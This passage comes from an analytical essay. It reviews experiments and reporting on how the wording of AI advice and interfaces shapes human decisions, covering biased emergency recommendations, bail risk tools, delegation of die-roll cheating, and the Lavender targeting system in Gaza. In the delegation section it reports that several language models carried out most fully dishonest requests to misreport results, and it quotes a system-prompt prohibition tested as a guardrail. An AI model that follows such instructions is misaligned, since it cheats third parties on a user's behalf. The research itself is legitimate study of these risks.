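| Non-experts, African-American v. Caucasian | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
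| Non-experts, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias against African-American or Muslim men. Biased recommendations made both groups of participants more likely to call the police on these men, and clinicians were not clearly less affected than non-experts. When given biased flags instead, participants again showed no detectable bias.

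Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their "original, unbiased decision-making", a stronger claim than their data support. Among clinicians, the interval for race under biased flags runs up to 1.65, so the data are compatible with a bias as large as the one the recommendations produced. The researchers also analysed each group separately, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another does not establish that the two differ. A rough comparison of the published intervals suggests that recommendations produced a larger religious gap than flags among both clinicians and non-experts. For race, the difference between the two styles could be due to chance (p is about 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts). Hammaad Adam, the lead author, was more careful in MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, where he described the harm as limited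 but "not necessarily eliminated".

The baseline result also needs careful interpretation because the summaries stated race outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that the text did not.

### Did people weigh the flag or ignore it?

Adam's explanation is that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". The flag may also have carried less authority, if "you should" sounded like the system's final decision. Or participants may have used the flag less. The researchers measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a participant called them, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

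| Participants | Unbiased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Non-experts followed recommendations from both models but made no detectable use of flags from either. Their decisions stayed fair under biased flags probably because the flags hardly affected them, so this result is weak evidence in favour of flags. Suppose that 100 callers are dangerous, that operators working alone recognise 60 of them, and that a good tool would point out 20 more. Operators who ignore every flag avoid the tool's bias, as they would with no tool at all, but they also send unprotected medical crews to those 20 men.

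The clinicians' results are more encouraging. They made some use of the unbiased flag and none of the biased one, as one would hope if a flag leaves people free to judge. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is borderline, at about p = 0.05. Adam and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police more often overall. That would be a sensible reaction, but it would not mean that they had noticed the racism. They might not have rejected a model with the same racial bias that called for the police a normal number of times.

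The study also did not score decisions as right or wrong. "Unbiased" meant only that the model treated the groups of men alike, so the experiment cannot show how much useful advice people lost because of the flags.

The study also can't show that either wording changed how participants felt about sending police to a sick man, since those who followed the biased recommendation may only have shown automation bias. Adam suggests that a hiring tool could flag an applicant for a "possible lack of experience" instead of telling the employer to reject them. But the flag still labels a person, and the label may still be false if the model is prejudiced.

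### Later tests of the same contrast

The study used GPT-2, which is long obsolete, and the model's bias came from deliberate training, so the results don't measure how often current models give prejudiced advice. But people may still respond to being told what to do as the participants did.

Part of the finding has held up in a different task. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models. Participants showed little bias without suggestions but followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

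Recommendations can also change decisions in ways that an accuracy score misses. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true cases from false ones from how much evidence they want before saying yes. The threshold for saying yes is

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of true cases a person accepts, F is the share of false cases the person accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person wants less evidence. Suppose Anna calls the police on 80 of 100 violent men and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while Ben calls them on 60 and 20. Each is right 140 times out of 200, and they are equally good at telling the men apart. But Anna's c is −0.29 and Ben's is +0.29, and Anna sends the police to twice as many harmless men.

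In Benk and Miller's study, 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, a task with no moral content. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Compared with no AI, a bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. A tool that let people explore the evidence without recommending anything lowered it by 0.09, which was not reliably different from no AI. Overall accuracy was similar across conditions. These results fit Adam's account, although 0.19 and 0.09 are not far apart given standard errors of 0.06. People also took longer to decide without a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds against 28.9.

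Experiments with doctors are less favourable to withholding recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 medical providers simulated trauma cases under time pressure. Compared with no AI, an organised display of the patient's information plus a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80 percent. The display alone had no detectable effect, though the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Some recommendations were wrong, but in the 71 decisions where providers stayed long enough to see a wrong one, they changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice. The recommendation appeared after all the information, and many providers had already decided by then.

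The most direct challenge comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose cases that their AI tended to handle badly. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. The researchers expected the less directive kinds to protect physicians from bad advice. The table shows how often physicians chose a treatment that a panel of five experts had rated best, and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

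| Advice | Physicians' actual choices | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with a recommendation than with a list of options to avoid, although no kind of advice was significantly better or worse than none. When the recommendation was poor, as it often was, they tended to improve on it by choosing a similar treatment, for example accepting the advice on fluids but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. Several wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Even so, physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. A warning could also mislead them. When the list of options to avoid was poor, the share who chose a treatment on it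 fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent, although some of those treatments were good.

A list of treatments to avoid is not quite a flag in Adam's sense, because it describes actions rather than the patient. Still, the result is strong evidence against a general rule that less directive wording is safer. The number of available choices may explain part of the disagreement. Sivaraman's physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from, so they could follow part of the advice. Adam's participants could only choose whether to send the police, so they could not adapt a bad recommendation.

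### Bail hearings in Dane County

All of these were simulations. The best-known field comparison took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court randomised whether commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool based on age, criminal history and the current charge. Staff gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

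The printout combined both styles of advice. It gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and a recommendation on bail. The trial can therefore show the effect of the whole printout, but it cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the flag.

The package had fairly little effect. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim data in which decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and about 25 percent with it. Seeing the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which include some larger shifts. Among people who scored 5 for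 the risk of a new crime, the share released on a promise fell from 58 to 45 percent when the commissioner had the printout. Yet new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues' best guesses at why are that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail deterred very few people anyway.

So experienced officials did not simply obey an explicit recommendation. They also had much more to go on than Adam's participants, including a police affidavit and often the arguments of lawyers on both sides. A sister trial in Utah was closer to an operator's situation at a screen. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that judges there decided from files in an online system, without a live hearing. But like the first trial, it varied whether judges received the assessment, not how the assessment was worded.

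### A recommendation added to a known risk

Kentucky accidentally came closer to separating the recommendation from the risk information. Judges there decided on bail by telephone, usually within minutes, and could already hear whether a checklist rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The law left the checklist unchanged and recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases, using the high-risk defendants as a comparison group.

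Releases without money bail rose by about 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. The risk rating itself may explain part of that rise, because the law also required judges to consider it, and Albright estimates they had previously used it in only about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose ratings were unlikely to give the judge new information.

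Albright argues that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

P(detention) × C(detention) < P(misconduct) × C(misconduct)

where P is a probability and C is the cost to the judge's reputation. The left side applies if the judge requires money and the defendant cannot pay, and the right side if the judge releases someone who then offends or misses court. If a recommendation only conveyed risk, it would alter P(misconduct), and judges who already knew the rating would carry on as before. But a judge who followed the law's recommendation could blame the legislature if a release went wrong. That lowers C(misconduct) and makes release more attractive.

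This resembles Bandura's displacement of responsibility, except that here it made officials more lenient. An instruction can protect an operator from blame for leniency as well as for harm, so its moral effect depends partly on what it recommends. But Albright inferred the motive from the pattern of decisions and did not measure whether judges felt less responsible. The recommendation also came from a state legislature, and a software company's "you should" would probably give a judge much less protection from blame.

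## Giving an AI vague goals instead of explicit orders

Kentucky's judges received a recommendation, but people who use AI systems often give the instructions. The interface determines how plainly they have to state what they want. One tax program could require users to type in a false income in order to cheat, while another could offer a setting called "minimise my tax". *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences affect how often people cheat. Unlike a decision tool, the AI in these experiments carried out the act itself.

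### Ten rolls of a die

The researchers used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Earlier research found that behavior in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

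In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three interfaces to instruct a simple program to report for them. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a chatbot and for another person.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
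| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
| Written instructions | Told the chatbot or person what to do | About 75% |

In a second study of 801 people, those assigned an interface could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever interface they had, and they cheated about as often as people who had no choice. The results therefore don't depend on forcing people to delegate.

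The fall in honesty from 95 to 75 percent under explicit rules surprised the researchers. That interface is not vague, so handing over the task must have reduced honesty in some other way. Perhaps writing one false rule is easier than entering false numbers roll after roll, but the researchers did not test this.

### The same four cents

Suppose Ruth wants to earn slightly more than she is due. Under the rule interface, she has to enter the number the program will report for each face of the die. She could tell it to report a 3 whenever the die shows a 1 and keep the other five rules accurate. Two of her ten rolls are 1s, so her total rises from 35 to 39 cents. To get the full 60 cents, she would have to enter a 6 for every face, and five of those six rules would be false.

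Under the goal interface, Ruth turns the dial one notch away from "maximize accuracy". The program has a target total for each setting. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), which used the same procedure in a follow-up experiment, gives the target for that notch as 39. The program changes randomly chosen rolls, one at a time, until the total reaches the target. It might change a 5 and a 3 to 6s. Ruth earns the same 39 cents, but she hasn't specified any false reports, only expressed a preference between accuracy and profit, which both sound respectable.

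People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial spares them this discomfort by letting them request dishonesty without spelling it out. They predicted that people would be less honest with the dial and the training data than with explicit rules, and they were right.

The 15 percent honesty rate with the dial may exaggerate the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 percent of the time. Evidently, not everyone chose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the maximum, whereas random choice would have put only a sixth of them there. But participants who chose a middle setting may have wanted a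 compromise or been unsure what the dial did. The difference is still real, because the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people.

### Orders to cheat

Written instructions let the researchers compare how people and AI models respond to the same order. Another 975 participants acted as agents and reported die rolls on someone else's behalf. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the instruction's writer had wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

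The human agents and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. But when the instruction was fully dishonest, such as "please cheat for the maximum", GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the human agents. The researchers found the same pattern in a tax game, where participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. GPT-4 complied with 61 percent of the fully dishonest requests, and the human agents complied with 26 percent.

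The human agents resemble an operator in some ways more than the people who instructed them do, because they had to decide whether to carry out somebody else's wishes. Many objected when bluntly told to cheat. Their response to requests for partial cheating was harder to interpret, partly because those instructions were less clear. A vague goal might therefore weaken two safeguards, since the person giving the order doesn't have to state the wrong and the person receiving it has less to object to. The experiment supports the claim about the person giving the order better than the claim about the person receiving it.

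Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three messages. A general message said that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". A more specific one said that reporting the die rolls inaccurately is dishonest. The third was a prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's instruction.

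Without these messages, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. Each message, in either position, stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases. The other three models usually cheated unless the prohibition appeared at the end of the user's instruction. In the tax game, all three messages worked fairly well at the end of the user's instruction, except with Llama. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models behave.

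In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, points out that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. But the researchers appended the sentence automatically, and a software company could do the same. The company would also have to anticipate each kind of misconduct and write a prohibition for it, which is harder.

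### Conscience, deniability or confusion

Someone who turns the dial to "maximize profit" may feel less bad about cheating, may want an excuse in case anyone asks, or may not realise that the dial produces false reports. These possibilities are hard to separate in the original experiments because, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, the interfaces differed in several ways at once. Writing six rules is a different task from choosing a dataset or moving a dial. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern in the answers.

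Engelmann and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, therefore kept the dial and varied only its labels and whether participants could preview what the program would report at each setting. Half of the 788 participants had the preview. Separately, half saw the original labels, while the other half saw "maximize honesty" at one end and "maximize cheating" at the other. Each row of the table shows results for one of these variations, averaged over the other.

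| Version of the dial | Average setting, 1 to 7 | Chose full honesty | Chose maximum over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 4.09 | 22% | 24% |
| Preview | 4.28 | 20% | 27% |
| "Accuracy" and "profit" | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| "Honesty" and "cheating" | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

The preview had no detectable effect on cheating, although people who had it looked at 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 among those without it, and predicted their earnings more accurately. Confusion about what the dial did is therefore unlikely to explain much of the cheating. People also still cheated when they could see the result in advance, which counts against the simplest version of the deniability argument, in which people cheat because they can avoid knowing exactly what the program will do.

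Changing the labels reduced cheating, and the effect did not differ reliably between people who had the preview and people who didn't. The dial worked the same way and paid the same amount under either pair of labels, so this is one of the cleaner demonstrations that a word on an interface can change what its user does. The result also fits Capraro and Vanzo's finding that people took less from a stranger when the instructions called it stealing.

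It is less clear whether the word "cheating" affected people's consciences. Participants who saw it thought that choosing a high setting was less permissible, and they felt less honest about their choice. But they did not report more guilt, which was low in every group. They may also have inferred from the label what the rules allowed. A researcher who offers a setting called "maximize profit" in a paid experiment could seem to be allowing it, whereas "maximize cheating" makes the researcher's disapproval clear. An operator might likewise take an employer's labels to mean that management has approved every setting on the dial, in which case choosing a high one would reflect a mistake about permission more than a failure to care.

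Even with the word "cheating" on the dial, 70 percent of people asked for at least some over-reporting. In the original study, only about 25 percent did so with explicit rules. The two experiments recruited different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the label accounts for only part of the gap between the dial and explicit rules. The dial also makes it easy to cheat a little, and a fifth of Engelmann's participants chose the exact midpoint. Several said they had tried to balance honesty against money.

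Even a participant who has studied the preview can still claim to other people to have meant something innocent. Rahwan notes that nobody could tell from a log showing "maximize my profit" whether the user had wanted the system to cheat. People might exploit this with instructions like one quoted in Scientific American, in which a participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Based on what the writers said they had wanted the agent to report, about 25 percent of the instructions counted as requests to cheat. Independent readers put the figure at 40 percent, and most of the difference concerned partial cheating. Some writers may have understated their intentions, but the readers may also have been too suspicious.

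Yet people who could hint freely in their own words cheated no more than those who had to write explicit rules, so the opportunity to be vague is evidently not enough. The goal interface may matter because it supplies the vague phrase, so users don't have to write a hint and notice themselves doing it. A researcher could test this by offering a menu of ready-made instructions, including one that only hints at cheating. Neither study told half its participants that someone would later ask them to explain their choice, which would help test deniability towards others.

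People can also get dishonest behavior from an agent without instructing it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how each had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment with human delegates in which people tended to choose whoever would give the least to others. An agency that picks software by its past results could similarly select for dishonesty without asking for it.

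Vagueness about how a machine checks people's work may matter too. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports another die-roll experiment, in which either a person or a machine could catch and punish false reports. When participants did not know the rules for detecting cheating, they cheated by a larger amount under the machine auditor than under the human one. The paper suggests an opaque machine makes cheating easier to justify. But participants may have thought the machine was less likely to catch them, which would be a judgment about risk.

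### When someone else pays

In the die-roll task, a participant who cheated as much as possible gained 25 cents, and only the researchers lost money. Cheating in the tax game came closer to harming someone, because 35 percent of declared income went to the Red Cross, but the loss fell on a large charity rather than a person the participant could picture. Participants asked AI agents to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and human agents to declare 85.0 percent, a small but statistically significant difference. They gave only written instructions in this game. Neither Köbis nor Engelmann tested a dial for setting vague goals in a task where cheating would cost a third party money, let alone injure anyone.

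Operators also seldom profit personally from approving a harmful act, but they may gain relief from a hard decision. Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied that motive in *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two experiments with 5,639 people. Participants could choose between donating a mosquito net to one child and donating vitamin A to seven, or they could hand the choice to a delegate and never learn the outcome. The researchers paid out one donation in ten, and participants' own pay did not depend on the choice.

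People delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another participant. They also rated AI as better at moral decisions when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as a convenient belief that helps people displace responsibility. Their participants knew almost nothing about how the AI would decide, which made such a belief easy to hold. Because both donations would do good, the experiment shows that people may use AI to avoid a difficult choice, but it doesn't show that they would use it to approve a harm.

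RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes early results from experiments by Inês Terrucha and Köbis on four games that set self-interest against the interests of others. Delegating to AI reduced cooperation in three of the games, but people made more generous choices when they delegated in the fourth, the Dictator Game. In that game, one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. It resembles an operator's position more than the other three do, since the person affected by the decision cannot respond to it.

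## Lavender and the target lists in Gaza

A person on a military target list, like the recipient in the Dictator Game, has no say in the decision. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report on how Israeli officers had used such lists in Gaza. It is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to find people to kill. The article gives at most their initials, and the Israeli military denies much of what they said.

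### From a rating to a bombed house

According to the officers, a program called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People whose rating passed a threshold became potential targets. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommended a machine of this kind. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

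At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For junior suspects, the officers told Abraham, the only remaining check on identity was that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B., a senior officer who called himself "a stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

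Fifty checks of that length take about 17 minutes. B. may have had plenty of other work, but the checks were probably short mainly because the procedure required so little.

Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family's home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. An alert could be out of date by the time of the strike. In one case, officers learned at 8 p.m. that a man was home, and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had left by then, but two other families with children were inside.

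A separate tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings to attack. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military said the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. In an earlier +972 report quoted by The Conversation, a former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

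### Words for people, houses and bombs

The table groups terms from Abraham's article by how they might weaken self-reproach. The officers did not group the terms this way themselves, and some terms could fit in more than one group.

| Term | What it referred to | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "Took out" | Killed | Softened act |
| "Collateral damage" | Civilians killed in a strike on someone else | Softened act |
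| "Incrimination" | Establishing that the army could treat someone as a target | Softened act |
| "Human target" | Someone the army could kill at home with civilians nearby | Reduced person |
| "Garbage targets" | Low-ranking suspects | Reduced person |
| "Broad hunting" | Pasting hundreds of names into tracking software and waiting to see whom the army could kill | Reduced person |
| "Marked" house | A family home selected for bombing | Abstraction |
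| "Collateral damage degree" | The number of civilians officers could kill along with one target | Abstraction |
| "Dumb bomb" | An unguided bomb, which could destroy a house and everyone in it | Abstraction |
| "Floor bomb" | A more precise and expensive bomb | Abstraction |

The officers used these terms in interviews, so some may never have appeared on a screen. A harsh term also doesn't always show a hardened attitude. The officer who coined "garbage targets" was describing his surprise that the army would bomb a house to kill such an unimportant soldier. He may have been expressing contempt for the men, for the orders, or for both.

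The name "Where's Daddy?" doesn't fit any of the three groups. It presents the targeted man as a father and implies a child waiting for him, which is more personal than the name and age that made people less willing to hurt John in Rai and colleagues' experiment. The name may have made light of the software's purpose. Either way, officers evidently used the software despite the reminder that a target had a family.

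The term "human target" also mattered because its scope changed. In earlier wars, it meant a senior commander, and officers spent a long time checking the evidence against each one. After 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. An officer might still have associated the term with careful checking, although the officers Abraham interviewed clearly knew the policy had changed.

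The other term was "Hamas operative". A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. This made the program more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication. A loosely used label can therefore put the wrong people on a target list without affecting any officer's moral judgment.

Israeli officers shorten the Hebrew for "collateral damage" to NAZA, which is also the title of a 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, the army gave each potential strike a NAZA number, in which a baby and an adult each counted as one unit. The article describes this number as a limit on the civilian deaths the army would accept, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* describes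 it as a forecast of the casualties the army expected. An officer who reads "15" needs to know which meaning applies.

Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that the term obscures how many deaths the army foresaw. It may well hide that number from the public, but it can hardly have misled officers whose job was to work with it. If the term affected those officers, it would have to be through the part of the euphemism effect that remained in experiments after people knew what the softened name meant.

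Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, defends the targeting system as designed to minimise casualties. An estimate of civilian deaths can make an officer consider them, but it can also lead the officer to stop considering them once the figure is below the limit. The officers also said the estimates were poor. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had gone, it counted a house of ten people as five, even if several other families were sheltering there.

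### What a mark conceals

A mark is either present or absent, while the ratings behind Lavender's marks ran from 1 to 100. B. said that the program produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak. At an error rate of 10 percent, the number of people wrongly marked would be

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

This calculation assumes that the sample was representative, that the staff checked it correctly, and that the error rate stayed the same when the army changed the threshold. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would give the estimate a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. It is also unclear what counted as an error. Abraham says the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, but he describes the errors as people outside its military wing. Hamas also runs a government, so a check for affiliation alone might count a civil servant as correctly identified.

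The figure of 3,700 is not a death count, because officers would have removed any women they noticed and the army may never have attacked many of the men. The military denies that it had such a kill list.

The average error rate also doesn't show how much the risk of a mistake varies. The figures below are invented, but the first three rows add up to 37,000 marks and 3,700 errors.

| Rating | People | Wrongly marked | Error rate at this rating | Error rate for everyone at or above it |
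|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 15,000 | 300 | 2% | 2% |
| 80–89 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 70–79 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22% | 10% |
| 60–69 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 16.4% |

Suppose the threshold is 70 and an officer knows that the list as a whole is 90 percent accurate. The officer will trust the mark too much for a man rated 71 and too little for one rated 99. Suppose the army then lowers the threshold to 60, which adds 10,000 people, 40 percent of them marked by mistake. An officer reviewing the new names may still think of the list as 90 percent accurate.

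B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that officers were under constant pressure to find more. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

Showing the rating would help only if officers had the time and authority to act on it. Officers told Abraham that the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer who approves a wrongly marked man as a target may sincerely believe the man is a militant.

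But the officers also knew that Lavender had marked some people wrongly. One said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so officers could go ahead without being sure about any particular person. The same list can be described as "ninety percent accurate" or as "3,700 people wrongly marked", and it is probably easier to approve under the first description. The officers' testimony can't show whether the second would have changed any decisions.

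### The military's account and outside assessments

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published an account in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. According to the IDF (2024), Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence, and being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Analysts must follow the same rules for the Gospel's suggestions.

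Much of the IDF's account describes what the regulations require, while Abraham's sources described what they did. Both could be accurate if officers routinely ignored the regulations. But some claims conflict directly. The IDF says it does not approve strikes by category, whereas the officers said they were permitted a fixed number of civilian deaths for every junior suspect.

The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a recording Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The tool may not have been Lavender, but the IDF's denial covers any such system.

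Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as assigning people ratings to label them as military targets, which is closer to the officers' account than to the IDF's. The organisation sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024, had received no answer by September, and called for impartial investigations. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence suggested more concern with speed than with accuracy.

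Legal opinion is divided on whether the army used the tools lawfully, which is a separate question from whether the tools' wording affected anyone. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* describes an erosion of civilian protection. In a September 2026 interview titled *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

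Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that the film's witnesses saw only part of the targeting process, and that casualty estimates informed decisions but were not themselves decisions. This is a fair caution about an analyst who approves a name and never learns what a commander checked later, but it applies less well to an officer in the film who says he gave clearance to bomb.

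### Rules, pressure and revenge

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that software dehumanizes the people it targets. He writes, "A person reduced to a data point is easier to kill." He may be right, but his essay also contains evidence for another explanation, pressure from above. According to an Israeli newspaper account he cites, the chief of staff reported about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000 and told him to "bring down buildings". Officers under that kind of pressure would probably have approved more strikes regardless of how their software labeled the people killed.

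The timing is another reason not to give Lavender's marks too much weight. The army approved automatic use of its lists about two weeks into the war, but B. said officers were already attacking almost without regard to civilian deaths in the first week. He told Abraham that the army had destroyed four buildings when it knew the target was in one of them.

B. also described a rule change that is the closest thing in the testimony to a comparison. The army at first allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, then lowered the limit to five, and later raised it again. B. said the limit of five made it "really difficult" to attack because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The vocabulary presumably stayed the same throughout, so the lower limit seems to have restrained officers without any change in wording. This is one man's recollection, and it does not rule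 out that the wording also had an effect.

In a report carried by the NZ Herald, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment likewise attributes the higher death toll to a combination of looser limits on civilian casualties, faster targeting and doubtful accuracy. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that how the army uses these systems comes down to "human decisions".

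All six of Abraham's sources said that the 7 October attack greatly influenced the army's policy on civilian deaths, and two used the word "revenge". B. said that everyone around him had lost someone. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is the article's most direct remark about conscience, but it concerns handing a judgment to a machine, not the labels the machine gave people. The remark resembles displaced responsibility, although B. also had a sensible reason to distrust the judgment of grieving people.

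The case cannot show how much the wording contributed, because no known group of officers worked under the same rules and pressures with plainer terms. If the testimony is accurate, officers approved killings on very little information when the army told them it was enough. The army's approval records might show how decisions changed with the threshold and the civilian limit, but they would not isolate the effect of the wording.

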